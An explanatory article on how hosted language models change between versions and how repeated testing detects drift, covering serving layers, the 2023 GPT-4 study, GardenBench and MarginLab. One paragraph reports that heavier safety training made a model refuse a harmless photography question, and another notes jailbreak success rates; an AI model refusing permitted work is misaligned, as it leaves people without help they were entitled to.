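# Repeated testing of deployed language models across versions and updates

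## What can change in a hosted model, and what a repeated test holds fixed

A hosted language model is an AI system that produces text and runs on its provider's computers. People use it over the internet, either through a chat application such as ChatGPT or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. The provider can change the system after release, sometimes without changing its name. Repeated testing can reveal such changes. A tester gives the model the same tasks under the same conditions every day, week or release, and compares each set of results with an earlier set, the baseline.

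Drift is any change over time in how a system behaves on the same inputs, for better or worse. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the narrower term "silent update" for a change to a deployed system that affects its behaviour and that no public notice ties to a named version and a date.

### One request, from the user to the weights and back

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's assistant whether they can return a jacket after forty days. The shop's software puts a system prompt, a standing block of instructions that the customer never sees, before the question. It may also search the shop's own documents and add the passage about returns, a step called retrieval, or give the model tools, such as one for looking up an order. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue for judging this whole chain instead of the model alone, since an answer can be fluent but wrong because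 the search returned an outdated document. The shop controls these parts of its assistant, while a provider controls them in its own chat application.

The request then goes to the provider with a model name, and software there looks up which model that name currently refers to. Safety classifiers, which are separate filters for dangerous requests, may block it. A router determines where the request is sent, which can include which model answers it. Default settings apply wherever the shop left a setting blank. An important one on current models is reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

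The text then reaches the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. The weights can vary too, because a provider can store them with fewer digits to make the model cheaper to run, and the rounding can change some answers. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published. The hosting company Together AI serves it in a compact number format called MXFP4, while its competitor Groq serves the same weights at a precision it does not disclose.

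The model uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A sampler picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The classifiers can still cut off an answer while it is being returned. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a conversation on its chat service can then move to a different model if the user has opted in to switching.

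The serving layer is everything between the weights and the user: routing, number precision, system prompt, filters, and default settings. Abraham and Bucknall instead class rounding as a change to the model, and they treat differences between a provider's chatbot and its API as a separate layer. For a tester, the boundary matters less than the fact that a provider can change any of these parts without retraining anything.

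Providers sometimes change the software that serves a model without changing the model's weights. In February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company reworked its serving software so that GPT-5.2 ran about 40% faster on the same weights. Such a speed-up may leave every answer unchanged, but a customer couldn't tell from the model's name whether it had. Abbas and colleagues suggest that a system close to its capacity might respond to heavy load by cutting off part of the input or turning off a checking step. They present this as a design risk and report no case of it. If it happens, the model's behaviour could vary with the time of day.

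Default settings can also change when a customer switches models. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* lists the default effort level as high for Claude Opus 5, medium for Opus 5.5 and high for Fable 5.2. A company that never set the effort level would get less reasoning after moving from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, and more after moving from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2. Neither change would trigger an error, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns customers coming from Opus 5.5 that the difference shows up only in cost, speed and results.

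### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is a version of a model that the provider says is fixed. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a different snapshot. OpenAI's chat-latest is an alias, and OpenAI moved it to a new snapshot on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. In June OpenAI defined it as the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, and from August as the latest model available to paying subscribers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months, by Abraham and Bucknall's count. Google changes the model behind its "latest" names at each new release and promises two weeks' notice by email. It promises only that its stable models "usually don't change".

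A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6, a name in the same format, is itself a snapshot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version so that behaviour stays consistent, but it lists the alias and the only available snapshot under the same undated name, so customers can't request a more specific version.

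Even when a snapshot is pinned, the software around the model can change. Anthropic commits to keeping the weights and configuration of a model ID unchanged, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, and that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

So a test run at release describes one combination of weights and serving layer on one date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later it fixed an image-encoding bug that had been degrading both models' image understanding, and it advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Any image scores from those three days described a system that had since changed, though the model names had not. OpenAI published a dated notice of the fix. When a provider publishes no notice, the old scores stay in circulation and readers have no reason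 to doubt them. Outsiders also have difficulty telling which version a published evaluation covered.

### What the protocol has to pin down

If the system can move, the test must not. A test protocol is the written set of conditions that a tester holds fixed between runs, and it has to cover more than the questions:

- the exact model name in the request, and whether it is a snapshot or an alias
- the host and the channel, since Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not
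- the full text of every prompt, including the system prompt (or its absence) and the order of any answer options
- every setting the provider accepts, written out even where it matches today's default
- tools and retrieved documents, preferably frozen copies, because a live web search brings in a changing world
- the number of attempts at each task, and a rule for counting refusals, errors and answers that run out of space
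- the grading method, including the version of any model that does the grading
- the schedule

Testers usually take too little care in setting the maximum output length. Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning counts toward this limit, so a low limit can end a response before any visible text appears. A grader that marks blank responses as wrong would then record a loss of ability when the tester had only set the limit too low.

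Testers cannot hold some other things fixed and can only record them, including the date and time, the raw answers, the reason each answer stopped, and the model that produced it. The model needs recording because some providers now let a second model answer requests that the first one's classifiers decline. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, can turn this on for Claude models. According to the institute's *Fallbacks* page, the software logs which model produced each answer. A tester who ignored that log could average results from two models into one score.

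*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) treats the model version, the form of the request and the serving date as "part of the measured system", and its protocol is a good example of tight control. Huang put twenty moral dilemmas to ten models in about 1.35 million requests. Each request was a new single-turn conversation with no tools, no system prompt and the same sampling setting. Huang disclosed that two Gemini models received one extra line telling them how to format the answer.

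The results also show why the wording of a repeated test has to stay the same. Huang asked whether a model approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed it. A consistent respondent who says yes to one should say no to the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, tended so strongly to answer "no" to both that the effect measured 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Someone who reworded a question between two test dates could easily mistake an effect like this for drift.

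### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Even with the protocol and the system fixed, two runs will rarely match word for word. Most of the variation is deliberate, because the sampler draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how often the sampler picks a less likely token, and at temperature zero it always picks the most likely one. Some providers also accept a seed, a number that makes the random draws repeatable.

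Neither control removes all the variation. According to *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), an unofficial developer guide, Anthropic has stated that temperature zero never guaranteed identical outputs. One reason is that computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the last digits. In standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which pair is added first. A provider's machines process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of additions. This usually has no visible effect, but when two candidate tokens are almost tied, a small rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

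Some of the newest models no longer give testers these controls. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, and its API does not return token probabilities, which would show small shifts more directly than the text does. Claude Fable 5.2 also requires customers to omit the sampling settings. Testers are left with repetition, which means asking the same question many times on each date and comparing the spread of answers between dates. Abraham and Bucknall add that a seed or a zero temperature could only make the answers of one snapshot more consistent. Neither setting ensures that the same snapshot will still be there next month.

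### Changed, better or worse, and why

People who ask whether a model "got worse" are often combining three questions that call for different tests.

A change detector compares a model's current outputs with its earlier ones and can show only whether they differ. It needs no correct answers, and its prompts can be trivial, so it can require few resources.

To judge whether a model has become better or worse, the tester needs tasks with a grading rule, and the result applies only to the kind of task tested. The tester must also decide what counts as better, since a model that refuses more dangerous requests and more harmless ones has improved in one way and worsened in another.

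A tester can rarely tell from scores alone what caused a change. To find out, the tester has to vary one part at a time, by sending the same prompts with and without a system prompt, setting the effort level explicitly, or trying the same snapshot through a second host. If the weights are public, the tester can also run a copy on their own machine as a fixed point of comparison. Abraham and Bucknall concede that when the weights are not public, an outsider cannot directly tell a change in the model from a change in the systems around it. Anthropic tells customers who see odd behaviour from a previously stable model ID that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. That explanation is reasonable, but it depends on Anthropic keeping its promise not to change the weights.

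A new version of a model can match the old one's test score and still do worse on some items. Suppose the old version passes 70 of 100 items. The new version also passes 70, but 10 items that used to fail now pass and 10 that used to pass now fail. The net change, the difference between the two scores, is zero, while the flip rate, the share of items whose outcome differs in either direction, is 20%. A company whose product depends on the ten lost items has a problem that can't be seen in the overall score. OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2023 for letting customers pin a version. It said that most metrics had improved but performance on some tasks might get worse, in a passage that a contributor quotes in the developer-forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*.

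Flips also happen by chance. If a model passes an item half the time, two single runs will give different results on that item half the time. A test of 100 items that includes 40 like this would produce about 20 flips even if nothing had changed.

A null test measures background noise as the difference between two samples from the same unchanged model. Outsiders cannot be sure that a hosted model stayed unchanged between the samples, so it is safest to collect both at once, alternating requests between them.

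A paired comparison compares two versions' results on each item in the same set. Some items are much harder than others, and pairing keeps that variation from obscuring the difference between the versions. It is also the only way to identify flips, which are items whose result changes from one version to the other.

Power is the probability that a test detects a real change of a given size. A negative result from a test with low power is very weak evidence that the model stayed the same.

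A false alarm is a report of change when nothing changed. A tester who runs a test with a 5% false-alarm risk every day should expect about 18 false alarms a year. Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm reduces that number, but with the same number of items it also reduces the test's power to detect real changes. Using more items or more attempts at each can restore some of that power, but the tester must repeat the extra work at every run.

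## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 retested after three months in 2023

In July 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou, computer scientists at Stanford and Berkeley, released a comparison of two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models that then ran ChatGPT. Later work on drift builds on this study. *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, a short workshop version, reports the study's best-known result, that the March version of GPT-4 distinguished prime from composite numbers with 84% accuracy and the June version with 51%.

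OpenAI had publicly announced the update that the study measured. *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced the June versions on 13 June, two weeks before the names gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo began to point to them. The March versions stayed available under dated names such as gpt-4-0314, so the researchers could test old and new side by side. They measured the change that customers using the undated names received on 27 June, which customers could avoid by pinning the March version.

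### Eight tasks, two versions

The full paper covers eight tasks. The percentages below are accuracy, except for the sensitive and opinion questions, where they are the share of questions the model answered.

| Task | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling primes from composites (1,000 numbers) | 84% to 51% | much better in June |
| Counting "happy" numbers in a short range | 83.6% to 35.2% | 30.6% to 48.2% |
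| Sensitive questions (100) | 21% to 5% | 2% to 8% |
| Opinion survey questions (1,506) | 97.6% to 22.1% | up about 2 points |
| Code that runs exactly as delivered (50 problems) | 52% to 10% | 22% to 2% |
| Questions that need several lookups in Wikipedia | 1.2% to 37.8% | down almost 9 points |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% to 82.4% | down 0.8 points |
| Visual puzzles written as grids of numbers (467) | up about 2 points | up about 2 points |

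The two models often changed in opposite directions. GPT-4 also became more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's restrictions. When the researchers wrapped the sensitive questions in a popular jailbreak, the March version of GPT-4 answered 78% of them and the June version answered 31%. GPT-3.5's rate fell only slightly, from 100% to 96%.

The researchers also measured how much of the difference on the opinion survey was due to chance. GPT-3.5 answered nearly every question in both versions, but 27% of its answers changed between them. When each version was given the whole survey twice, the March version gave different answers to 2.8% of questions and the June version to 7.0%. This kind of null test, which later drift studies also rely on, shows that most of the 27% was real change.

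The medical questions had no such check. GPT-3.5's accuracy on them fell by less than one percentage point, yet 27.9% of its answers differed between versions. GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four points, and 12.2% of its answers differed. These percentages are not quite flip rates, because they include an unknown amount of noise and an answer can change from one wrong option to another. They are still a good early example of a score staying steady while many answers change. The paper gives contradictory figures for the visual puzzles: more than 90% of answers stayed identical according to the text, but more than 60% changed according to a caption.

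### A test with only one right answer

The first preprint had reported a much larger fall for primes, from 97.6% to 2.4%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* describes the headlines that followed, some of which declared that ChatGPT was becoming stupider.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, examined the published data and explained their objection in Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so the right answer was always yes. They tested the same models on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, while the June version almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that only the default guess had changed.

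The choice of test numbers can determine whether accuracy appears to change. On a test of 500 primes, a program that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%, though neither does any arithmetic. A provider that replaced the first program with the second would appear to have made its product much worse. If the test also included 500 composites, both programs would score 50%, and the replacement would not change the score.

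Chen and colleagues revised the paper in August 2023, adding 500 composite numbers drawn at random from the same range as the primes, which produced the 84% and 51% figures. The fall shrank from 95 points to 33, so most of the original drop came from the one-sided test. If both versions had only been giving a default answer, both would have scored about 50%, but only the June version did. The March version had therefore been doing something that the June version no longer did when given the same prompt.

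That something may have been modest. If the results on primes carried over from the first preprint, the March version must have got about 70% of the composites right, and the June version nearly all of them. About two thirds of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5. So consider a third program, which answers "composite" to those numbers and "prime" to all others:

| Rule | 500 primes | 500 primes and 500 random composites | 500 primes and 500 composites with no factor under 30 |
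|---|---|---|---|
| Always "prime" | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Always "composite" | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Look at the last digit | 100% | about 84% | 50% |

The last column matches the composites that Narayanan and Kapoor used. They had removed every number with a factor below 30 to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. On the remaining numbers, a program that uses that shortcut gives the same answers as one that always says "prime". This would explain why one team found the March version competent and the other found it hopeless. The match with 84% could also be a coincidence. The researchers released the models' answers, and sorting them by last digit would show whether it is.

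Another part of the dispute was whether the March version did the arithmetic that it wrote out. The Normal Tech article quotes an answer about 19,997 in which GPT-4 listed the possible factors and then simply stated that none of them divided the number. In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues printed a second run on 19,997 with a division written out for almost every candidate, which is better evidence that the model did the work. But they also printed an answer about 4,323, and in at least that case the written steps did not produce the answer. The model wrote that dividing by 3 gives "1441 with a remainder", although 3 divides 4,323 exactly. It made the same mistake with 11 and concluded that the number was prime.

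The happy-number test is stronger evidence that GPT-4 had lost something useful. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 19 leads to 82, 68, 100 and then 1. The models had to count the happy numbers in a short range, so a yes-or-no default can't explain the scores. Asking the March version of GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 27.0% to 83.6%. The same request raised the June version's accuracy only from 32.0% to 35.2%, and that version usually answered that there was exactly one happy number. The June version also mostly ignored the request on the prime-number questions and answered only yes or no, a behavior that Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced.

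### Right answers in the wrong format

The share of answers counted as working code fell from 52% to 10% because the June version had started to put Markdown markers around its code, the symbols that make a chat window display text as a program. The researchers sent each answer straight to LeetCode, a website that runs programs against tests, and it could not run answers that contained these markers. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct.

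When Chen and colleagues stripped out the extra text for the revision, GPT-4 passed 52% of the problems in March and 70% in June, so the apparent collapse became an improvement. The difference is only nine problems out of fifty, and chance could account for a good part of it. They also kept the original figure, arguing that the prompt had asked for the code only. This is fair, provided readers understand that the 10% measures how well the model followed an instruction, not how well it programmed.

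Formatting also distorted another result, this time in the June version's favor. The Wikipedia questions went through LangChain, a software framework that requires replies in a fixed pattern. In one example, the March version of GPT-4 found the right answer but did not use the pattern, and LangChain returned an error. Much of the rise from 1.2% to 37.8% therefore probably came from the June version's formatting, and the scores don't show a thirtyfold gain in knowledge.

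The revised paper attributed much of the drift to GPT-4 becoming worse at following instructions. Some of the evidence for this has the same weakness as the code test. When the researchers asked for a yes or no in square brackets, the share of acceptable answers fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, but the June version did put its answer in brackets and failed because it capitalised the first letter. Other results are harder to dismiss. When told not to apologise or mention being an AI, GPT-4 complied on 74% of the sensitive questions in March and 19% in June. It followed simple, single editing instructions about as well as before, but its accuracy fell by 24 points when it had to both remove quotation marks and add commas.

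### Changed behaviour and lost capability

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's behaviour, which is what it does with a particular prompt, from its capability, which is what it can do with a suitable one. A model acquires most of its capabilities in pre-training, a long and expensive first stage that providers don't repeat for an update. Updates usually come from fine-tuning, a cheaper stage that shapes how the model responds and can bring out or suppress capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected behaviour to change a good deal between versions and capability to stay roughly the same.

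That argument rests on how developers build models. Showing by testing that a capability has gone would require many different prompts to all fail on the new version, and the study used the same prompts throughout, as a retest normally should. In slides from October 2023, after the revision, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) still found "no evidence of capability degradation" and held that slightly different prompts would bring the ability out. This seems right as a judgement of the study's evidence, but it does not establish that the June version could still do everything the March version could.

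In *How is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?*, a talk from later that year, Zou suggested safety training as one possible cause of the drift. The researchers could not experiment on OpenAI's models, so they trained openly available LLaMA models on examples of safe responses to dangerous questions. After 500 examples, a model was safer and would still suggest where to shoot a photo, but after 1,500 it refused. Safety training can evidently damage other behaviour, but only OpenAI could say whether this is what happened to GPT-4.

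Whether a model has lost capability or only changed its behaviour may matter little to a company whose product has stopped working. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University who had built data interfaces on GPT, told Scientific American that when the behaviour changes, "your whole application that you built on top starts misbehaving". Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, doubted that GPT-4 had declined at all but still objected to building software on a platform that changed every few months without documentation.

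The distinction matters when the company tries to repair the product. It can remove Markdown markers with a line or two of code, and it can often restore step-by-step reasoning with a new prompt. If the model has lost the capability itself, no prompt will help, and the company has to stay on the old snapshot or find another model. Staying on the old snapshot is a temporary fix, because OpenAI retires old versions. After customers complained, OpenAI postponed the retirement of the March version of GPT-4 from September 2023 to June 2024 at the earliest.

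### The long-term study that was meant to follow

Chen and colleagues wrote that they planned to keep testing GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models regularly in a long-term study. They do not seem to have published such a study. The workshop version in late 2023 used the same two pairs of snapshots, as did the journal version, which Price (2024) announced the following March in *How is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing Over Time?* SourcePulse's *LLMDrift*, a summary of the project's public code and data, records that the researchers added monitoring code in January 2024 and now lists the project as inactive. The study therefore has only two data points for each model, which can show a difference but cannot establish a trend or show whether June was unusual.

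Others, including GardenBench and MarginLab, later took up daily testing. But in August 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) was still calling on researchers who study language models in politics to replace one-off audits with daily or weekly monitoring, arguing that nobody can go back and collect the answers a model gave in the past.

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 in September 2024 and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 in March 2026. It scheduled the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to shut down on 23 October 2026. Anyone can still regrade the answers that Chen and colleagues saved, but a researcher with a better set of composite numbers can no longer test the March version on them through OpenAI's standard API.

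## GardenBench and MarginLab: the same tests every day

In 2026 two small projects, GardenBench and MarginLab, began publishing daily test results for hosted models. GardenBench tests many models on about a hundred short questions each, and MarginLab tests one coding tool on fifty programming tasks. Each project recorded a fall in scores shortly before the provider acknowledged a change, but both falls were small enough that chance could explain them.

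### A hundred everyday questions

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for ordinary users. Most of the team were interns at Canada's Investigative Journalism Foundation when they built it. Its 11 suites contain tasks such as naming a bird from a photo, counting the clothes in a closet, listing the stops between two stations on a transit map and decoding a word. A model gets one attempt at each task, without tools, and a program passes the answer only if it exactly matches the correct one. The team sends every model identical requests, starting at 2 a.m. Eastern time, and counts an answer that takes more than five minutes as a failure.

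The paper gives the number of tests as 105 in one place and 102 in another, and its table of suites adds up to 107. The figure of 102 may leave out the five questions in the Self-Check suite, which are about the model itself and its surroundings, including today's date. This suite is a poor fit for a comparison over time, because the date changes every day and a model without tools has no access to it unless the serving layer supplies it.

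The published results cover 16 models from seven providers between 17 and 31 August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with an average of 73%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 72%. Three models cannot read images and were tested only on the four text suites, where DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 87%, DeepSeek V4 Flash 82% and Cohere's Command R+ 19%.

According to the paper, five of the models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, ran only weekly or "bi-weekly" to save money. Their scores suggest that they ran almost every day. GPT-5.5's accuracy on the nine bookshelf questions was 9.63%, and the smallest number of runs that gives this figure is fifteen, with 13 correct answers out of 135.

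Exact matching makes grading cheap and repeatable, but it also penalises correct answers for their formatting, as the code test did in the 2023 study of GPT-4. The team chose to fail correct answers that came with extra text because the prompts had asked for the answer alone. Anthropic's models often added their reasoning anyway, which may be why Claude Fable 5 scored 15% on the ciphers while Claude Opus 5 scored 85%. If an update changed how often a model includes its reasoning, its GardenBench score could change a lot even if it decoded words just as well.

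GardenBench also tests models through their APIs, but the consumers it is meant for mostly use chat applications. In August, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary conversation in ChatGPT. The company announced no matching change to the API, according to DataNorth AI's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*, so GardenBench would probably have missed the update.

### How much a score moves by chance

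All the models' scores moved from day to day in August, and some models swapped places in the ranking. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues took this as a sign that models may both improve and degrade after release. We should estimate how much an unchanged model's scores would move before accepting that interpretation.

The standard error is the usual measure of this. It is roughly the typical distance between one run's score and the average over many runs. For n independent questions with a pass rate p, it is

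√(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 102 questions and a pass rate of 70%, the standard error is 4.5 percentage points. When comparing two runs, both scores vary, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 6.4 points. It would therefore not be unusual for an unchanged model to score 70% one day and 64% the next.

These are upper limits, because the formula treats every question as equally uncertain. A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong adds no noise when repeated. For example, Claude Opus 5 named every country correctly on every run. Using the separate accuracies for eight of the suites lowers the limit for GPT-5.6 Sol on those suites from 5.1 points to 3.7. The true figure is probably lower still, because questions within a suite also differ in difficulty.

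Even so, chance could easily account for most of the variation the team saw. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 were one point apart on average, so they would often swap places even if neither had changed. The DeepSeek models had the largest swings and also answered the fewest questions. With 35 questions and a pass rate of 85%, the standard error is up to 6 points, and a single question is worth about 3 points.

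The paper reports no null test, so it is harder to tell whether chance explains all of it. The team could have run the whole set twice in the same hour on a few dates and compared the variation within a date with the variation between dates. That would also have helped with real problems that have little to do with the model's ability. Kimi K2.6 failed to answer within five minutes 8% of the time, so a slowdown at its host could look like a loss of accuracy. A run at 2 a.m. Eastern time would also miss any decline that happens only during busy American office hours.

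### The July dip in GPT-5.6 Sol

The team's best candidate for a real change comes from a trial run between 20 and 28 July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost 75% on 26 July, its highest result so far, then fell slightly on 27 July, back below GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. On 29 July OpenAI announced on X that it had changed the model since release. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that this change may have caused the fall.

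This is weak evidence because a model's best score is usually partly luck, so the next one tends to be lower even if the model hasn't changed. The team calls the fall slight. It also describes OpenAI's post as an announcement of enhancements, but doesn't say when they took effect.

OpenAI also published a blog post on 29 July that may concern the same change. According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *OpenAI部署GPT-5.6优化自身推理性能，端到端服务成本降低20%* (2026), the post described using GPT-5.6 Sol to optimise the software that serves the GPT-5.6 models, which cut the cost of serving them by up to 20%. The connection with the post on X is a guess. If it is right, OpenAI had changed the serving layer to save money, which is what users tend to suspect when a model seems worse. A careful before-and-after test would have been useful here, but GardenBench made only one attempt at each question per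 day, which was too few for one.

### Fifty programming tasks in the real tool

People who program with AI often complain that a model has declined since its release, but their impressions are hard to trust. In a Hacker News discussion from January 2026, preserved on the site frontpage, a developer of another AI product described announcing updates that had not gone out, after which users immediately praised the restored performance.

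MarginLab built its tracker to replace such impressions with a measurement, after Anthropic reported in September 2025 that faults had degraded Claude. Every day the tracker gives 50 tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, through the same command-line program that customers use. The tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark built from real software projects. The model receives a project and a description of a feature to add, and it passes if its code satisfies hidden tests without breaking anything that worked before. Scale Labs, which publishes the benchmark, reports 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public.

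The tracker always uses the latest release of Claude Code and Anthropic's newest suitable model, according to qwesr123 in *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. It therefore measures what customers get. But Anthropic frequently updates Claude Code's instructions and tools, so a lower score could come from the tool, the model or the servers. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists other quantities that MarginLab records, including tokens, running time and the number of tool calls. These can hint at the cause. For instance, if the model starts making twice as many tool calls to solve the same tasks, the way it works has probably changed.

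Commenters in the discussion on frontpage suggested two ways to narrow down the cause further. The first was to run Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model, on the same tasks. If Anthropic were secretly substituting it for Opus 4.5 at busy times, as some users suspected, the tracker's scores should drop to Sonnet's level and later jump back. The second was to run an openly available model as a control. If both models' scores fell, that would point to a problem with the test.

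### From 58% to 54% in January 2026

In late January MarginLab reported that Claude Code with Opus 4.5 had passed 54% of 655 runs over the previous month, against a baseline of 58%, and called the drop statistically significant. Thariq, a member of Anthropic's Claude Code team, replied on Hacker News that the company had introduced a fault in Claude Code's harness on 26 January and rolled the change back on 28 January. The harness is the software that passes instructions and tool results between the model and the user's computer.

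This fault probably does not explain the whole fall, because it lasted three days at most, or about 150 runs at MarginLab's pace. To lower the average of 655 runs by four points on its own, it would have had to cut the pass rate on those days from 58% to about 40%. The tracker should have shown that as a sharp drop at the end of the month.

It isn't clear that the month-long fall was real. At these pass rates, the standard error for 655 runs is about 1.9 points. If the 58% baseline is exact, the 4-point fall is about 2.1 standard errors, just past the usual significance cut-off of 1.96. But MarginLab also estimated its baseline from a limited number of runs. If it used another 655, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, and the same fall is only 1.5 standard errors. An unchanged model would produce a difference at least that large about one time in seven.

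A commenter on frontpage raised this objection, saying that MarginLab seemed to count the uncertainty in only one of the two numbers. The thresholds on the tracker's later version suggest the same method. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a single day's 50 runs had to differ from the baseline by about 13.8 points to count as significant. The formula gives that threshold for a pass rate of 55% if the baseline is treated as exact. For the January result to stay significant with an estimated baseline, MarginLab would have needed about 6,500 baseline runs, or 130 days of testing.

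The choice of baseline period matters too. Another commenter noticed that the graph began on 8 January, although Opus 4.5 had come out in November, and asked whether that had been an unusually good day. Others thought MarginLab had started collecting data then. People who run a tracker can avoid this suspicion by choosing the baseline period before anyone sees the scores.

The January result justifies further investigation but does not establish that Opus 4.5 got worse. Anthropic confirmed a fault in the tool, but its reply does not make clear how much the fault affected the score. MarginLab later moved the tracker to Opus 4.6 and was still publishing readings in April 2026.

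### How many runs are enough

Ofir Press, who co-authored the original SWE-bench, said in the frontpage discussion that he would use 300 tasks and run them five or ten times a day. MarginLab uses 50, but the arithmetic justifies the much larger test he proposed.

Suppose the pass rate falls from 55% to 52%, and a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. The number of runs needed in each period is

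(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.52 × 0.48) / 0.03²

or about 4,300. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm risk at 5% and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Because the size of the fall is squared, a fall half as large needs about four times as many runs. At 50 runs a day, 4,300 takes nearly three months, and the tester needs as many again for the baseline. At Press's rate of 1,500 to 3,000 runs a day, each period would take two or three days.

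MarginLab's developers put the API cost of 50 tasks with Opus 4.5 at $100 to $150. They ran the tests through a $200-a-month subscription instead. At API prices, 4,300 runs would cost roughly $9,000 to $13,000, and one day of testing under Press's plan would cost $3,000 to $9,000.

GardenBench is far cheaper per run, at about $50 for all 16 models. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues compare this with the cost of several large benchmarks, and a Princeton leaderboard's page on *Claude Code* lists the cost of running that tool once on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research. The last column shows what each would cost if run daily.

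| One run | Cost | Every day for a year |
|---|---|---|
| GardenBench, 16 models | about $50 | about $18,000 |
| CORE-Bench Hard in Claude Code, one model | $66 to $332 | $24,000 to $121,000 |
| MarginLab's 50 tasks, one model, at API prices | $100 to $150 | $37,000 to $55,000 |
| GAIA, a test for AI assistants | over $2,829 | over $1 million |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra | $26,000 | about $9.5 million |
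| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, nine models on nine benchmarks | $40,000 | about $14.6 million |

Few outsiders could afford the tests in the bottom half of this table even once a month. GardenBench is affordable because its questions and most of the answers are short. The tradeoff is that it can detect only large changes in any one model and reveals little about how well models do long tasks. A tester who only wants to know whether a model has changed at all can spend much less, since some change detectors need only a few tokens per request.

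### Getting more out of the same tasks

The figure of 4,300 runs assumes that each run uses a new task. Reusing a fixed set of tasks makes the results much less noisy. Suppose a model always passes 20 of 50 tasks, always fails 15 and passes the other 15 half the time. Its average score is 55%. The standard formula gives a standard error of 7.0 points for one pass through the set, because it treats every task as having a 55% chance of success. Only 15 tasks have uncertain results, so the actual standard error is 3.9 points. If the other 35 stay this predictable, the tester needs about 1,300 runs per period to detect a 3-point fall, less than a third as many.

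Press believed MarginLab was using a fixed subset of 50 tasks. If so, its January result was somewhat stronger than the calculated 1.5 standard errors suggest. How much stronger depends on how often the model gives different results on the same task, which MarginLab could work out from its own records.

Pairing uses the same fact when a tester has only one run of each version. Say the old version passes 174 of 300 tasks and the new one passes 162, again a fall from 58% to 54%. If the runs are treated as separate samples, the difference is 1.0 standard error, which is far from significant. Now suppose a task-by-task comparison shows that the new version lost 24 tasks and gained 12. The 264 tasks with the same result in both runs don't show which version is better, so the tester only needs to check whether 24 against 12 is a surprising split of the other 36. The difference is 12 and its standard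 error is √36, or 6, so the fall is now 2.0 standard errors and just significant.

Results from reused tasks concern those particular tasks. Fifty tasks from a few software projects may miss a decline in other kinds of programming, however many times the tester repeats them. Noise can also affect many tasks at once. If the provider's servers have problems for an hour, all 50 runs may be affected, and treating them as independent makes the result look more certain than it is.

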